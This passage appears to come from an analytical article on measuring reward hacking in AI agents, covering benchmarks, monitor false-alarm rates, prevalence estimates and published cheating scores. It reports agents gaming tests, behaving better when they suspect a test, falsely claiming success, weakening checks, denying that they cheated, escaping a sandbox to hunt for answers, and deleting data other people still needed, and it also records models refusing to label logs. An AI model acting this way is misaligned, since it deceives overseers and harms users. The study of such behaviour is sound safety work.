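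Some of these logged runs are also open to interpretation. The folder's README lists its contents as reference solutions and test files, but has no rule against reading them. In one run without a warning about vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user that it had matched its solution to them, and offered to redo the work without them. The evaluator would rightly discard that score, but a company worried about deception would see a large difference between this run and one in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been warned, decided that applying the solution file was "valid problem-solving".

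The alarm also covers only the planted files. If an agent uses some other trick to pass, the log records no hack, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds.

### Types that neither design can represent

Impossible tasks need a check that contradicts the instructions, and planted loopholes need an act that a program can log. Many hacks have neither. No single act separates a padded essay from a thorough one, and no test of a poem's reviewer can be passed only through flattery. Leaving unfavourable results out of a report is an omission, so it leaves no act to log. Goal misgeneralisation involves no loophole, because the reward is correct. Experimenters can sometimes build a measurable substitute, such as the word-limit task Yan and Hewitt used, but it covers only a small part of the type of hacking it represents.

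Neither design can represent a hack that nobody anticipated. HackBench widens the range of types by inserting hacks into honest runs, but it has the same limit, because a person or model has to think of each hack first.

The benchmarks also measure different tendencies. Roth and colleagues ran four models on their own tasks, on *ImpossibleBench* and on *EvilGenie*. Each model hacked 78–100% of the impossible tasks in *ImpossibleBench* and at most 2% of the tasks in *EvilGenie*. GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the planted loopholes and least often on the impossible tasks.

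A newer difficulty is that a model may recognise a planted loophole as a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task with a planted loophole on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of the other planted loopholes, but it did exploit unplanted flaws in the scoring of an ordinary benchmark task. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, planted loopholes will increasingly measure how models behave when they suspect they are being tested.

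In the same post, the author nearly mislabelled a hack after skimming the few runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating. The runs at first looked like false alarms because of how Fable 5.2 described its solutions, but a closer look showed that the descriptions gave different numbers from the code. Human review can fail when the reviewer relies on the agent's own account, which is often the quickest evidence to read.

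### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even with perfect labels, a monitor that does well on a benchmark can overwhelm reviewers with false alarms, because hacks are much rarer in ordinary use than in the benchmark. Suppose a company screens 10,000 runs, of which 100 contain hacks. A monitor that flags 5% of honest runs would raise 495 false alarms from the 9,900 honest runs.

In *Terminal Wrench*, the monitor caught 82% of hacks at this false-positive rate when it could read the agents' reasoning. Here, that would mean 82 hacks among 577 alerts, so 14% of the alerts would be correct. With only actions and tool outputs, the monitor caught 44% of hacks, which would mean 539 alerts, 8% of them correct. At 20 minutes per alert, reviewers would spend 2.3 hours per hack found with the reasoning and 4.1 hours without it.

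In general, if a share $\pi$ of runs contain hacks, $t$ is the true-positive rate and $f$ is the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With $t$ at 82% and $f$ at 5%, the results for 10,000 runs are:

| Runs with hacks | Hacks caught | False alarms | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,100 | 250 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 820 | 450 | 65% |
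| 100 | 82 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | 500 | 2% |

The top row resembles a balanced benchmark, where such a monitor looks excellent. If 1% of runs contain hacks, the company would have to reduce the false-positive rate to about 0.8%, while still catching as many hacks, to make half of the alerts correct. It would also need many runs known to be honest to confirm that rate, since 0.8% of 500 honest runs is only four false alarms.

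Passing every alert to a second monitor reduces false alarms if the two monitors make different mistakes. One with an independent 5% false-positive rate would cut 495 false alarms to about 25. But language models tend to give similar answers, so the real reduction is likely to be smaller.

### Newer models as auditors

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's monitoring tests in October with two of METR's original monitors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the deliberate underperformance. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs, and the researchers kept the prompt close to METR's original rather than rewording it until these models agreed.

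METR's own best monitor had caught 87% of the hacks. Newer models may not explain all of the improvement. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, apparently a summary of the same study, reports that GPT-5 caught 98%, and GPT-5 was already among METR's monitors. The hacks come from MALT, so the high figures apply to hacks that METR's staff had been able to find.

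Hall and Thompson also added a second dataset, of risky behaviour by agents working for real users. They conclude that catching more of the problems means more false alarms for people to review. They consider the models they tested extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. OpenTools puts the ratio at 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. This ratio depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. An auditor that catches 98% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean runs would produce it if about 3% of runs contained hacks, but would produce five false alarms for every catch if 1% did.

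In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a security evaluation. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson recount that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. METR warned that these agents were often unreliable, and that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. This looks like the same weakness that led Claude Opus 4 to accept the story about backward compatibility.

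### Estimating how common hacking is

A company that wants to know whether hacking is increasing doesn't need to identify every hacked run. It can correct the share of runs that a monitor flags, $q$, for the monitor's known error rates:

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{t - f}.$$

In the example of 10,000 runs, the monitor flags 577, so $q$ is 5.77%. With $t$ at 82% and $f$ at 5%, the formula correctly estimates that 1% of runs contain hacks, although most of the alerts are wrong. But the estimate is sensitive to $f$. It would be 1.6% if the company believed that the false-positive rate was 4.5%, and 0.35% if it believed the rate was 5.5%. For rare behaviour, a low and well-measured false-positive rate matters more than a high catch rate.

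Zhang (2026) took this approach in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce. It covered about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. Zhang used a language-model judge to detect two behaviours that overlap with reward hacking. "Overselling" means making misleading claims of success. For example, one agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the tests as converted. "Monitor evasion" means weakening tests or reviews without the user's permission. The judge marked a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

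| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Zhang refined the judge's instructions with particular attention to false positives in severe cases, and there is some evidence that this worked. The share of Transluce's 3,671 sessions that the judge flagged for severe monitor evasion rounds to 0.0%, which means it flagged at most one. Its false-positive rate on sessions of that kind must therefore be very low. Most of the roughly 95 cases it flagged in SWE-chat are probably real, unless those sessions are far more confusing to judge. It is harder to know how many severe cases the judge missed, but a judge tuned to avoid false alarms is likely to miss some.

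The rate differed greatly between the two collections, as did the users, projects and models, so 2% can't be taken as the rate for coding agents in general. Zhang also advises against comparing models within the study, because each ran on a different, non-random set of sessions.

Checking for missed cases by hand takes far more work than checking alerts. In the example of 10,000 runs, the 9,423 unflagged runs include 18 hacks that the monitor missed. A reviewer who read 300 of those runs at random would have a better than even chance of finding no hacks, and might conclude that the monitor misses nothing. Mixing known hacks into the stream and counting how many the monitor flags takes less work, but it works only for the types of hack that someone has already collected.

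Asking the agent whether it cheated is even easier, but unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK AI Security Institute tested on security tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. A denial is therefore weak evidence that an agent did not cheat, though an admission is still useful.

### What a published cheating rate measures

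In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that models can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments. Tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary all count as cheating. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

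GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The gap between the two Gemini models is too large for any plausible blind spot in the tests to explain. Smaller differences are less conclusive. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and in no others would score 4%, so the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and a model at 4.1% could come from a single scenario.

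InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports a cheating rate of exactly 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. On the planted loopholes that peralice used, Fable 5.2 averaged about 10% and Opus 5.5 about 30%. The models look equally honest on the first set of tests, but Opus 5.5 cheats about three times as often on the second. Both results could be correct, because each benchmark offers only certain opportunities to cheat and can detect only certain kinds of cheating. A model that switched to kinds of cheating a test doesn't detect would get a better score without cheating any less.

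This can happen even without training against the test. In Kouremetis's experiment, increasingly strict instructions cut the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test infrastructure. An audit that checked only web searches would have overstated the improvement.

### Whether the methods would notice a higher risk

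The same doubt applies to a developer's assurance that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low, partly because the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that its assessments missed. The strength of that argument depends on how likely the assessments were to detect such misalignment.

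Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of a serious hidden problem at 20% before testing, and the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests find a real problem 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2%. If they find it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 15%.

Anthropic's report lists limitations that could cause its tests to miss a problem. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected.

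Outside review of the argument has so far been limited. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report, so they judged Anthropic's account of its tests without running their own. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.
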